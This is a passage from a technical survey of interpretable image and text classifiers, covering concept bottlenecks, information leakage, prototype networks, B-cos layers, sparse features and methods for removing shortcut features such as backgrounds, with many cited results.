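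They compared it with a black-box network that predicts emotions directly, and with a network that has the same seven-unit layer but no concept loss, so its units can represent anything. They then attacked each model by making tiny changes to the sound's spectrogram, chosen to push the predicted ratings as far as possible from the correct ones. The attack increased the errors of the other two networks much more than those of the concept bottleneck. The bottleneck was about as robust as networks trained on attacked examples, a standard defence that takes a lot of computation.

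The network without a concept loss was fragile, which shows that a narrow layer is not enough. But the concept loss also added training data. The emotion ratings covered 360 excerpts, while the musical qualities came from 5,000 labelled snippets, and no network was trained on those snippets without a bottleneck. The readable model was also less accurate on unaltered music. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the true ones, compared with 0.73 for the black box.

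Resisting tiny, calculated changes to the input is also different from ignoring a spurious feature, which stays plainly present in the input. Attacks can also target the human-readable concept layer. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes attacks on image models that erase or introduce concepts without changing the predicted class, so that a correct answer comes with a false explanation.

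### What a concept score can carry

Sinha and Zhang also report evidence that a concept's score does not always come from the part of the image that shows the concept. In one set of experiments, heatmaps for individual concepts also covered the background. In another, models still detected a concept after researchers masked the part of the image showing it.

Leakage is a separate problem, and it can occur even when every concept prediction is correct. A score is usually a number rather than a yes or no, and its exact value can carry extra information. Suppose there are four equally common species:

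| Species | Webbed feet | Concept score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard | yes | 0.95 | yes |
| Gull | yes | 0.85 | yes |
| Robin | no | 0.15 | no |
| Woodpecker | no | 0.05 | no |

Identifying one of four species takes two bits of information. The score supplies both bits, although the true attribute, webbed feet, supplies only one. A person reading the layer learns only that mallards and gulls both have webbed feet, but the next layer can separate the two species by whether the score is above 0.9.

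Joint training rewards a model for using the score for feet to separate gulls from mallards. Lowering the gull's score from 0.95 to 0.85 raises the concept loss by about 0.11, but Koh and colleagues weighted that loss by λ = 0.01 for birds, so the total loss rises by only about 0.001. Telling the two species apart instead of guessing can lower the task loss by as much as 0.69. The difference in scores could come from anything that separates the species in training, including how much open sea is in the picture. The background would then affect the output through the score for feet.

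Independent training mostly avoids leakage, because its second part learns from true yes-or-no labels and so cannot learn the code. Independent training did as well as joint training on TravelingBirds, so the gain there does not seem to depend on leakage.

#### Measuring leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out definitions that follow two 2025 papers, by Parisini and colleagues and by Makonnen and colleagues. They use mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's representation of it, and *Y* the class:

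$$\text{task leakage:} \quad I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

$$\text{inter-concept leakage:} \quad I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

In the example, the first inequality compares two bits with one. For real models, researchers have to estimate these quantities because the representations are continuous and often high-dimensional.

A simpler test is to replace the concepts with nonsense and see whether accuracy falls. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that get their concepts from a vision-language model instead of human annotators. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy stayed above 85% when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

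The reason is algebraic. In many of these models, one matrix $W_c$ turns image features *h* into concept scores and another, $W_f$, turns the scores into classes. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one:

$$W_f\,(W_c\,h) = (W_f W_c)\,h = W h$$

With enough concepts, the second matrix can undo the first and produce the best-fitting linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Such a model should therefore have no direct advantage over an ordinary linear classifier on the same features. Tapli and colleagues prevent this by adding a nonlinear layer to the concept predictor, which makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts again.

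Another solution is to allow only a few concepts per class. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* tested how well such sparse models ignore redundant concepts. The researchers added irrelevant concepts whose scores were noisy, altered copies of the real ones, then had each model select five concepts per class. On Waterbirds, 78% of the concepts a linear model selected were these copies.

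The study's own model chose no copied concepts. It replaces the weighted sum with a sum of curves, one per concept, extracted from an ensemble of decision trees. A mathematical constraint, the Hoeffding decomposition, gives a concept a curve only if the concept adds information that the others lack. The advantage was smaller on the task with 200 bird species, where 24% of the chosen concepts were copies, compared with 72% for the linear model. The method addresses leakage between concepts, but task leakage can still occur, according to the paper.

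#### Is there a bottleneck at all?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but the objective doesn't penalise a unit for containing more. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

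They add a third loss that pulls each unit toward a value determined by the concept label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is proportional to

$$(z_j - m_j)^2, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if the concept is present} \\ -3 & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's value before the added noise. The noise makes small differences between images harder to use. In the example, the penalty would pull mallards and gulls toward the same value, so the unit could no longer tell them apart.

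This limits what a unit can express but not which evidence it uses. A unit that inferred webbed feet from the presence of water, and was right on every training image, would have no leakage by this standard but would still fail on an image of a duck on a lawn.

### When leakage is useful

A strict bottleneck loses accuracy when its list of concepts is incomplete, as most lists are. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model should then let the missing information through. In a bird task with only 22 attributes, an independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled units reached 73.3%. The second model's training also penalized mistakes it made after all its concepts were set to their true values.

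The leaky model predicted the concepts about as well as the strict one. For each class, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different starting points. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it supplies the missing information but leaves each concept's own information in the part of the model that a person would correct.

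This is a reasonable argument for accuracy but a weaker one for readability, because 500 smaller weights can together matter more than the five largest. It also doesn't address robustness to spurious features. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks and leaves it aside. The design doesn't stop the unlabelled units from encoding the background.

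Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, then showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the proposed conditions are not enough. They proved that a model can meet one condition exactly and the other almost exactly, yet correcting a concept can increase the model's error by any amount. For example, if a model often misses an attribute, its unlabelled units may learn to compensate. Correcting the attribute then leaves the compensation in place, so the model overshoots.

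People usually correct only a few concepts, so Verghese and colleagues also examined partial corrections. Training a model to predict well when every concept is correct did not reliably stop partial corrections from making its predictions worse. Adding a loss that penalises any correction with this effect greatly reduced the harm.

### Concept corrections under distribution shift

An expert can often read a noisy X-ray that confuses a network, and so can correct the concepts the network predicts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that correcting concepts on unfamiliar images works for plain bottlenecks but often fails for models designed to let extra information through.

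In a plain bottleneck, a correction replaces a score with a fixed value. Once an expert has corrected every concept, the final step uses nothing computed from the image, so the model does equally well on clean and noisy images. A concept embedding model represents each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and computes both from the image. A correction selects the right vector, but that vector still depends on the image. On noisy bird photographs, such a model stayed much less accurate than on clean ones even after the researchers had corrected every concept. They call this leakage poisoning, because the extra information that helps on familiar images becomes harmful on unfamiliar ones.

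Their alternative, MixCEM, builds each vector from a fixed part $\bar{c}$ and an image-dependent part $r(x)$, and reduces the second part when the network is unsure about the concept:

$$\text{concept vector} = \bar{c} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p})\big)\, r(x)$$

*H* is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted probability $\hat{p}$ that the concept is present. The vector keeps 92% of the image-dependent part when $\hat{p}$ is 0.99, 53% when it is 0.9, and none when it is 0.5. This approach is suited to handling noise, which makes concept predictions less certain. It may help less against a misleading background, because a clear picture of a lake could make the network confident that the bird has webbed feet.

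### Deleting background concepts

Removing spurious concepts from the model is a more lasting repair than correcting concepts one image at a time, which leaves the shortcut in place for the next image. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* tested this on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched birds and backgrounds in the training set. CLIP scored the concepts by comparing each image with phrases such as "duck-like body" or "lake". In both the linear and the Hoeffding models, the researchers either deleted the background concepts' contributions and left the rest of the model unchanged, or retrained the final step with a chosen subset of concepts.

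| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unedited | 99.7% | 61.2% | 22.1% | 88.3% |
| Linear, background deleted | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Linear, retrained on bird concepts | 99.6% | 74.5% | 35.2% | 77.3% |
| Hoeffding, unedited | 99.6% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 89.3% |
| Hoeffding, background deleted | 100% | 97.7% | 11.7% | 36.1% |
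| Hoeffding, retrained on bird concepts | 98.9% | 68.1% | 41.3% | 82.7% |
| Hoeffding, retrained on background concepts | 99.1% | 47.6% | 23.2% | 90.0% |

Retraining on bird concepts raised accuracy in both mismatched groups but lowered it somewhat for waterbirds on water. Deleting the background concepts without retraining worked much worse. In the Hoeffding model, accuracy fell by 23.2 points for waterbirds on land and by 53.2 points for waterbirds on water, though it rose by 39.7 points for landbirds on water. The model had learned to weigh bird concepts together with "lake" and "sea", and without these it classified most birds as landbirds.

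The result for the linear model is harder to explain. The paper describes the edited model as a trivial predictor with no useful information left, but a model that always gave the same answer would get both groups of one class right. The reported pattern of 0% and 100% scores instead matches a model that follows the background exactly, so the row may contain an error.

The last row shows that a concept's name is a poor guide to what its score measures. This model used only background concepts, so its predictions should not have depended on the bird. Yet on water backgrounds, it predicted "landbird" for 48% of the landbirds and only 10% of the waterbirds. CLIP computes every score from the whole image, so the score for "lake" may depend partly on the bird. A few of the concepts that the researchers classed as background, such as "matted" and "lacelike", could also describe feathers. The bird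 concepts had a similar problem. After retraining on these alone, the Hoeffding model still classified 83% of waterbirds correctly on water but only 41% on land.

Deletion also failed on a MetaShift task with five classes, in which the beds had cats on them in training and dogs in testing. Deleting the cat concept cut accuracy on beds from 78% to zero for the linear model, but only from 87% to 82% for the Hoeffding model. Over six such shifts, deleting the spurious concepts lowered average accuracy by 6.9 points for the linear model and 1.7 for the Hoeffding model.

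### Removal followed by retraining

Ordinary retraining can bring the shortcut back, because the training images still reward it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, had six people mark the spurious concepts in a linear model based on CLIP. After removal and ordinary retraining on Waterbirds, the model relied on new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo". Their method, CBDebug, therefore uses the rejected concepts to change the training data:

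1. It scores every training image on the rejected concepts, which gives approximate labels for the spurious feature.
2. It trains a small classifier to tell the real pairs of concept scores and class labels from pairs with shuffled class labels. If the classifier gives a probability η that an image's pair is a shuffled one, the image gets a weight of η / (1 − η). Unusual combinations get high weights.
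3. It blends some of the low-weight images with pictures of rejected concepts, for example adding bamboo to a waterbird on water.

The group counts in the 95% version of Waterbirds show how strong the weighting can be. With perfect background labels and a perfect classifier, a waterbird on land would get a weight of 14.7 and a waterbird on water 0.27, so each of the 56 waterbirds on land would count as much as 54 on water. Background and class would then be unrelated in the weighted data. If the training set had no such exceptions, the method would have no images to weight heavily.

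The table gives worst-group accuracy for the CLIP-based model. In two columns, a language model rather than a person chose the spurious concepts from the list of names.

| Method | Waterbirds, people choose | Waterbirds, language model chooses | MetaShift, people choose | CelebA, language model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.8% | 25.8% | 84.5% | 8.7% |
| Removal only | 13.9% | 2.5% | 73.9% | 6.5% |
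| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 38.0% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Reweighting without blending | 55.6% | 61.9% | 87.3% | 53.3% |
| CBDebug | 51.9% | 58.3% | 89.3% | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from reweighting, which worked better without the blending step on Waterbirds and CelebA. The results also varied a lot, and CBDebug had a standard deviation of about 16 points on Waterbirds when people chose the concepts. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

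Because its concepts are readable, CBDebug needs only a list of the unwanted ones and gets the labels from the model's own scores, whereas Group DRO needs someone to label the background of every training image. However, the participants knew they were looking for spurious concepts, and researchers had already identified the shortcut in these datasets, so the study doesn't show how often people would notice a shortcut that nobody had identified yet.

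The repair also started from a very weak model. Even after CBDebug, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was below the 60% to 75% that ordinary ResNet-50s reach in other papers without any repair. Enouen and Galhotra had a better starting point with PIP-Net, which uses image patches learned from the training photographs as concepts, instead of phrases. Removing the spurious concepts raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.9% to 74.4% without retraining and to 79.4% with it. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, compared with 10 to 30 in the CLIP-based model, which may be why it had enough bird features left after the removal.

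## Prototypes, aligned weights and sparse features

PIP-Net is one of several networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical patches from training images. Researchers have also tried to make internal features readable by changing how each unit responds to its input, or by letting only a few units respond at a time. None of these constraints specifies which features are relevant to the task.

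### Prototypes

The original network of this kind is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. It identifies a bird in three steps:

1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the image into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of features *z* at each location.
2. Each species has ten prototypes. A prototype *p* is also a list of features, and the network compares it with the closest location in the grid:

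$$\text{similarity} = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

3. A weighted sum of the similarities gives each species its score.

The constant ε is tiny. If it is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a prototype head of that species, and the wing scored 4.4 against a prototype wing.

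Training adds a cluster loss, which pulls at least one location in each image towards a prototype of the right species, and a separation loss, which pushes every location away from the prototypes of other species. The training procedure then replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species, so that a person can look at the patch.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the network learns.

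ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same architecture, and with two older architectures it was more accurate. However, Chen and colleagues obtained these results on photographs cropped to a box around the bird, which removes much of the background. On whole photographs, three of the networks were 4 to 6 points less accurate.

The two extra losses do not favour the bird over its surroundings. If a stretch of sea appears in every photograph of one species and in no others, a prototype of the sea satisfies both losses. This is harder in iFAM, where all classes share the same part prototypes. Chen and colleagues offer a way to prune background prototypes automatically, by removing those whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species. This would remove a patch of sky that many species share but keep a background that appears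 with only one species, which is the kind that creates a shortcut.

#### What the network finds similar

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that a ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to a person. They altered photographs too slightly for a person to see, while keeping the network's answer correct. The changes could make the network match a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach. In 200 test images, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to a different place, and succeeded with at least one of them in 99.5% of images for one network and 93.0% for another. Training on altered images reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points.

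Someone has to calculate such changes deliberately, so their second experiment is more relevant to shortcuts. They compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves artefacts that people barely notice. A network could then use the artefacts to tell which half of the species a bird belonged to. The table gives accuracy on test images with and without this added compression. It also gives results for networks trained with compression applied at random, regardless of species.

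| Network | Compressed by species in training: same compression in test | Compressed by species in training: no added compression in test | Compressed at random in training: same compression in test | Compressed at random in training: no added compression in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

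The images of the 100 uncompressed species are the same in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the other 100. Their accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points.

Someone inspecting the prototypes would not have noticed this dependence, because on compressed images the networks matched them to parts of the bird that a person would also have matched. Random compression largely solved the problem, but only someone who already suspected the file format would have tried it. The experiment shows that a person can find a shortcut by looking at prototypes only if the shortcut is visible in a patch. Prototypes may not have made the networks less robust, since an ordinary network might have learned the same shortcut.

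#### Rejecting prototypes

When a shortcut is visible, a person can reject the prototype that shows it. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) built a method for this, ProtoPDebug, in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*. The user sees each prototype on the training images where it responds most strongly and can mark it as bad or good. The method cuts out each bad patch, adds it to a list of forbidden patches and retrains the network with a forgetting loss:

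$$\text{forgetting loss} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p \in P_y,\ f \in F_y} \text{similarity}(p, f)$$

Here *v* is the number of classes, $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class *y*, and $F_y$ contains its forbidden patches. The loss is high if any prototype resembles a forbidden patch. A second loss keeps the prototypes close to the patches marked as good.

The researchers first added coloured squares to the training images of three bird species out of five. With a single example of each square marked as forbidden, the network did about as well on clean test images as one trained without the squares. An earlier method, which penalises prototypes for responding outside a hand-drawn outline, did not reach that level even with outlines for every training image. A forbidden patch applies to every image that contains something similar, whereas an outline applies to only one image. Even so, the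 corrected network sometimes used water as a prototype, because water had not been marked as forbidden.

They then chose five species for which ordinary ProtoPNets depended heavily on natural backgrounds. The first prototypes included branches and sky. After the user rejected these, new background prototypes appeared, including a chain in place of some of the branches. Every prototype was acceptable after two rounds of corrections. The average F1 score, which combines how many images of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. More than half of this gain came from one species, and the score for another species fell slightly.

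The improvement was larger for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where networks had relied on traces of how hospitals took and labelled the images. On X-rays from other collections, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still weak. If the score is for the positive class, labelling every test image as COVID-19 would give 0.51.

Retraining after each round of feedback is slow. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid it by freezing the prototypes and the network that computes the features. Only the final weights *w* can change. If $w^*$ are the best weights, $\ell$ is the training loss and θ is the highest loss the user will accept, then the acceptable weights are approximately those for which

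$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(w-w^*)^{\top} H\,(w-w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

The matrix *H* describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The inequality defines an ellipsoid of acceptable models. Removing a prototype leaves only the models that give it zero weight, which form a flat slice through the ellipsoid. Computing this slice takes seconds. If it is empty, every acceptable model uses that prototype.

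In their user study, 31 people with no special training tried to correct a network trained on images with coloured squares on 100 of the 200 bird species. They removed 81 prototypes on average, and the final networks lost only 0.5 points of validation accuracy. Simply setting the same weights to zero lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. However, the participants knew what to look for, as in the CBDebug study, and the number of prototypes they removed still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 45. The small loss of accuracy also doesn't show how much less the networks relied on the squares.

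In a test on photographs of skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues removed nine prototypes that duplicated others or fell outside the lesion, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program blocked the removal of another suspicious prototype, and when they forced it, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They treat the block as a useful warning. However, the program allows or blocks a removal based on the training loss, which a strong shortcut lowers a great deal, so it may block the removal of the shortcuts that matter most. Ordinary test images can't show whether the suspicious prototype was core or spurious.

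### Aligned weights

Like BagNets, prototype networks are limited because they compute the features of each patch with a deep network that is hard to interpret. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, instead changed every layer so that the whole calculation could be traced back to the pixels.

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs *x* by its weights *w* and adds up the results. This sum equals the length of *w* times the length of *x* times the cosine of the angle θ between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power *B*:

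$$\text{B-cos}(x) = \lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta|^{B}\,\text{sign}(\cos\theta)$$

With *B* = 2, a unit whose weights have a cosine of 0.9 with the input gives 81% of its maximum output, while one with a cosine of 0.5 gives only 25%. A unit reaches its maximum only if its weights point in the same direction as its input. Training the network to give large outputs for the right class therefore makes the weights resemble patterns in the images of that class.

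The explanation comes from rewriting the same formula. Each B-cos unit is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights equal to $|\cos\theta|^{B-1}$ times the original ones. For any given image the cosine is just a number, and a series of weighted sums can be combined into one. The output of the whole network is therefore

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

Multiplying each pixel by its weight in *W*(*x*) gives contributions that add up exactly to the output. To keep this property, Böhle and colleagues removed the usual activation functions and normalisation layers.

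A summary that is exact for one image doesn't predict how the output will change when the image does, because the weights in *W*(*x*) also change. Suppose a unit has *B* = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The input has length 5 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The summary weights are (0.6, 0), so the whole 1.8 comes from the first number. But changing the second number from 4 to 0 raises the output to 3, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. If the second number came from water in the background, the explanation would show no contribution from the water, even though removing it would change the output considerably.

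The layer's design also doesn't favor birds over backgrounds. Its weights come to resemble whatever distinguishes the classes in training, which in Waterbirds includes the water in the background.

#### Penalising explanations outside the object

To make a network use the object, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) trained it to produce explanations that fall on the object. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, they added the energy pointing game score to the training loss:

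$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \lambda \cdot \text{EPG}$$

Here a box drawn around the object replaces the exact outline, and λ sets how much the score counts. When used with boxes, one earlier penalty pushed the evidence to spread evenly over the box, including its background corners, and another did not penalize evidence outside the box. The EPG loss moves evidence into the box without constraining which parts of the box the network uses. It worked even when only 1% of the training images had boxes.

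On the 100% version of Waterbirds, a few boxes improved accuracy on test images with mismatched backgrounds. The boxes indicate which feature is core, so the gain depends on extra labels, as it does with group DRO.

The penalty also works without B-cos layers. Rao and colleagues applied it to ordinary ResNet-50s as well, using Grad-CAM heatmaps, and it moved the evidence onto the objects in both kinds of network. Adding boxes to a B-cos network tests only the effect of the boxes, so to measure the effect of the layer itself, one would have to compare B-cos and ordinary networks trained without boxes.

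B-cos helps here because the penalty acts on the exact contributions to the output instead of an estimate. A network could still satisfy the penalty without ignoring the background. In the example with input (3, 4), the second number contributes nothing, so a penalty on its contribution would already be zero, but changing that number would still change the output. Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds is therefore better evidence that the network ignores the background than the improved heatmaps are.

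### Sparse features

Many units in ordinary networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs and cars, which makes them hard to interpret. A monosemantic feature responds to a single recognisable thing. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of producing monosemantic features and found that these features could make classifiers more robust. Researchers had generally assumed that they reduced accuracy somewhat.

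**Non-negative contrastive learning** changes how the network first learns its features. Ordinary contrastive learning uses unlabelled photographs. It trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph and different features to different photographs. The similarity of two photographs *x* and *x*′ is the sum of the products of their features, $f(x) \cdot f(x')$. The non-negative version first replaces negative features with zero:

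$$\text{similarity} = \max(f(x), 0) \cdot \max(f(x'), 0)$$

In the ordinary version, a unit can separate dogs from cars by being positive for one and negative for the other. Without negative values, the lowest possible similarity is zero, and two photographs have zero similarity only if no unit is active for both. Training therefore encourages the model to represent different kinds of object with different units.

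**A sparse autoencoder** leaves the original network unchanged. It translates the network's features *f*(*x*) into a new list *z*, keeps only the *K* largest values and learns to reconstruct the original features from them:

$$z = \text{topK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(f(x)-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{f}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

In these experiments, *K* was 256 out of 2,048 values. Each image can use only a limited number of units, so the units tend to specialise.

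#### Noisy labels and altered images

Zhang and colleagues randomly replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Both datasets contain photographs in 100 classes.

| Dataset and features | No wrong labels | 50% wrong | 80% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
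| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet-100, sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet-100, non-negative | 66.7% | 62.3% | 57.6% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 54.5% | 49.9% | 45.0% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100, sparse autoencoder | 54.4% | 51.3% | 47.1% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100, non-negative | 52.8% | 52.3% | 48.0% | 44.9% |

With correct labels, the monosemantic features were slightly worse. With 90% wrong labels they were much better, by up to 13.7 points.

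Both kinds of monosemantic feature also did better when the labels were correct but the test images had random noise added, and their advantage grew with the amount of noise. They also did better on sketches and stylised images. This may be because they rely more on shape, but only a test that separates shape from texture could confirm it.

These gains may come from regularisation rather than from readability. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on a tenth of the training images, the non-negative constraint lowered accuracy on the training images but raised it on new ones by 3.9 points. Regularisation normally has this effect, and the same constraint may also make the features readable.

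They also applied the constraint when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning can undo some of a language model's safety training. After training on a sentiment task with the constraint, the model's replies had an average harm score of 3.5, compared with 7.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.8 before any fine-tuning. But after training on general instructions, the scores were almost the same for the two methods (6.0 and 6.1). In this experiment they measured how many internal values were zero, which doesn't show whether the rest were readable.

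#### The toy model

To explain the gains under label noise, Zhang and colleagues analysed a problem with only two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each is zero 20% of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and the label depends on which is larger. A network with room for a single unit can store $x_1$, which is monosemantic, or the mixture $x_1 - x_2$, which is polysemantic. They scored each option by the distance between the averages μ of the two classes, divided by the product of their standard deviations σ:

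$$J = \frac{|\mu_1-\mu_0|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1}$$

Without label noise, the mixture scores 10.2 and $x_1$ scores 6.2. They proved that label noise lowers the mixture's score faster than $x_1$'s, and that $x_1$ scores at least as high as the mixture once 25% or more of the labels are wrong.

The proof is less convincing than it seems, because *J* depends on the scale of the feature. Doubling all of a feature's values halves *J* but doesn't change how well a linear classifier can use the feature. Dividing by the square root of $\sigma_0\sigma_1$ instead removes the dependence on scale, and the mixture then scores higher than $x_1$ both with 25% wrong labels (0.88 to 0.65) and with 40% (0.33 to 0.25). This makes sense, since the mixture completely determines the true label and $x_1$ alone does not.

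A simulation with 40 features and room for only 20 supports their conclusion better. The monosemantic version did worse than the polysemantic one without noise, but better when 90% of the labels were wrong or the inputs were noisy. Its advantage under noise therefore appears in simple data as well as in photographs, but the theory doesn't yet explain it.

#### Why noise is a different test

Random label errors don't favour any particular wrong answer. If 90% of the labels in a 100-class dataset are wrong, 10% are right and each wrong class accounts for only about 0.9%. The right label is 11 times as common as any other, so a classifier can recover it by averaging over many examples. Features that make it harder to memorise individual examples should help with this. In the 100% version of Waterbirds, every label is correct, so there are no errors to average out.

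A monosemantic feature can also be spurious. A unit that responds only to water is easy to interpret, but it also gives a linear classifier a shortcut. The measure of monosemanticity that Zhang and colleagues used would not reveal the problem. It calculates, among the images that activate a unit, the share that belong to the most common class. In the training images of the 95% version of Waterbirds, a perfect water detector would score 85%.

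#### Muting shortcut units

If a single unit represents the background, it can be switched off. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the features that feed a network's final layer. Using a few images labelled for the shortcut, they found the 1% of autoencoder units most correlated with the shortcut and set them to zero. The autoencoder then reconstructed the features, and the network's original final layer used them to classify the image.

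The labelled images came in equal numbers from all four combinations of class and shortcut. This makes background unrelated to bird type, so a unit for webbed feet should have little correlation with water. In the original training images that correlation would be high, so the method could have muted the bird's features too.

The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images per group, compared with a standard method that trains a new final layer on those images. AlexNet is a much older network than ResNet-50. ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured bandages appear in half of the benign cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones.

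| Network and dataset | Unedited | New final layer, 25 | Muted units, 25 | New final layer, 200 | Muted units, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Muting worked very well for ResNet-50 when labels were scarce, but its advantage mostly disappeared with 200 labels per group. For AlexNet on Waterbirds, training a new final layer was better throughout. Muting worked about as well for ResNet-50 when all the labelled images came from one class, some with the shortcut and some without. This could help in medicine, where images of malignant tumours with bandages may be hard to find.

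These gains come from repair, which requires someone to know about the shortcut and label it. Nobody had to interpret the units, however, because the method chose them by their correlations. Ahsan and colleagues expected muting the network's original units to destroy useful information, but the comparison with a new final layer doesn't test this. Accuracy stayed about the same until they had muted more than 70% of the autoencoder's units, which they took as a sign that shortcut and core features were well separated. It could also mean that most of the units had little effect on the answer.

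#### Features that change with the data

A repair of this kind lasts only if the muted units represent the same thing in new conditions. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) use evidence from language models to argue that researchers can't yet rely on this. They cite a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which a feature for refusing requests, identified from chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the data used to train it, and changing the same feature can have different effects on similar inputs.

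Image models could have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct features with as little activity as possible, so when two things always appear together, using one unit for both takes less activity than using two. If the training images showed waterbirds only on water, turning off that unit would remove the bird along with the background.

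## Text classifiers that give their reasons before they answer

Text classifiers can use masks too. One network, the rationalizer, selects words or sentences from the text as a rationale. A second network, the predictor, classifies the text using only the rationale, so a person can read everything the predictor received. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) credits Lei and colleagues (2016) with the first design of this kind.

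For a text *x* divided into words or sentences, the rationalizer *R* outputs a mask *z* with a one for each piece it keeps and a zero for each piece it hides. The predictor *C* receives the text multiplied by the mask:

$$z = R(x), \quad z_i \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad \hat{y} = C(z \odot x)$$

The two networks are trained together on the classification error, with a limit on how much text the mask keeps. Training doesn't require labels marking the relevant words, although researchers sometimes add them.

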